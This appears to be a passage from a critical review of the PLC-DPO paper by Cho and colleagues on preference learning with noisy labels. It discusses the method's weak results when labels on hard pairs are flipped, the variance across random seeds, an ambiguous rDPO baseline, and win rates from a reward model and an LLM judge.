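The method did worse in another of the paper's experiments, in which the researchers flipped labels on hard pairs. The 73% figure fell to 29% with 5% of labels flipped, 49% with 20% and 59% with 30%. At 5%, the flipped labels had an average flipped weight of 7%, against 28% for the untouched ones, so the method treated the flipped labels as more reliable than the rest. Many human errors also fall on hard pairs, so this test may be closer to practice than one with random flips.

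Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors. They don't check what happens to correct labels that the model contradicts at first. A researcher could collect pairs with carefully verified labels, find those the model ranks wrongly after the initial phase, and count how many it ranks correctly by the end of training. Comparing that count with the one for ordinary DPO would show how often the method preserves mistakes.

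### Small tests and model judges

Most results for PLC-DPO come from one training run per setting, judged by one reward model. When Cho and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds and no added errors, the win rate on the Vicuna questions averaged 66.3% for PLC-DPO (standard deviation 7.0) and 58.5% for ROPO (standard deviation 2.5). DPO averaged 41.3% against one of its own runs, so changing only the seed can shift the result as much as changing the method. On the 2,000 UltraFeedback questions, ROPO was slightly ahead of PLC-DPO, at 55.8% to 54.8%.

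The paper's comparison with "rDPO" is also hard to interpret, because the results may not be for the robust loss. The paper's list of baselines cites a method for controlling answer length under that name, while another passage cites Chowdhury and colleagues for robust DPO.

A reward model may give higher scores to the same features of style that a correction method happens to strengthen. As a check, Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare some of the answers from models trained without added errors. On 200 questions from AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO won 56.75% of comparisons with DPO and ROPO won 56.5%. On the 80 Vicuna questions, PLC-DPO won 61.25% and ROPO won 55%. Both methods therefore improved on DPO under the second judge as well as the reward model, but their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were almost the same.
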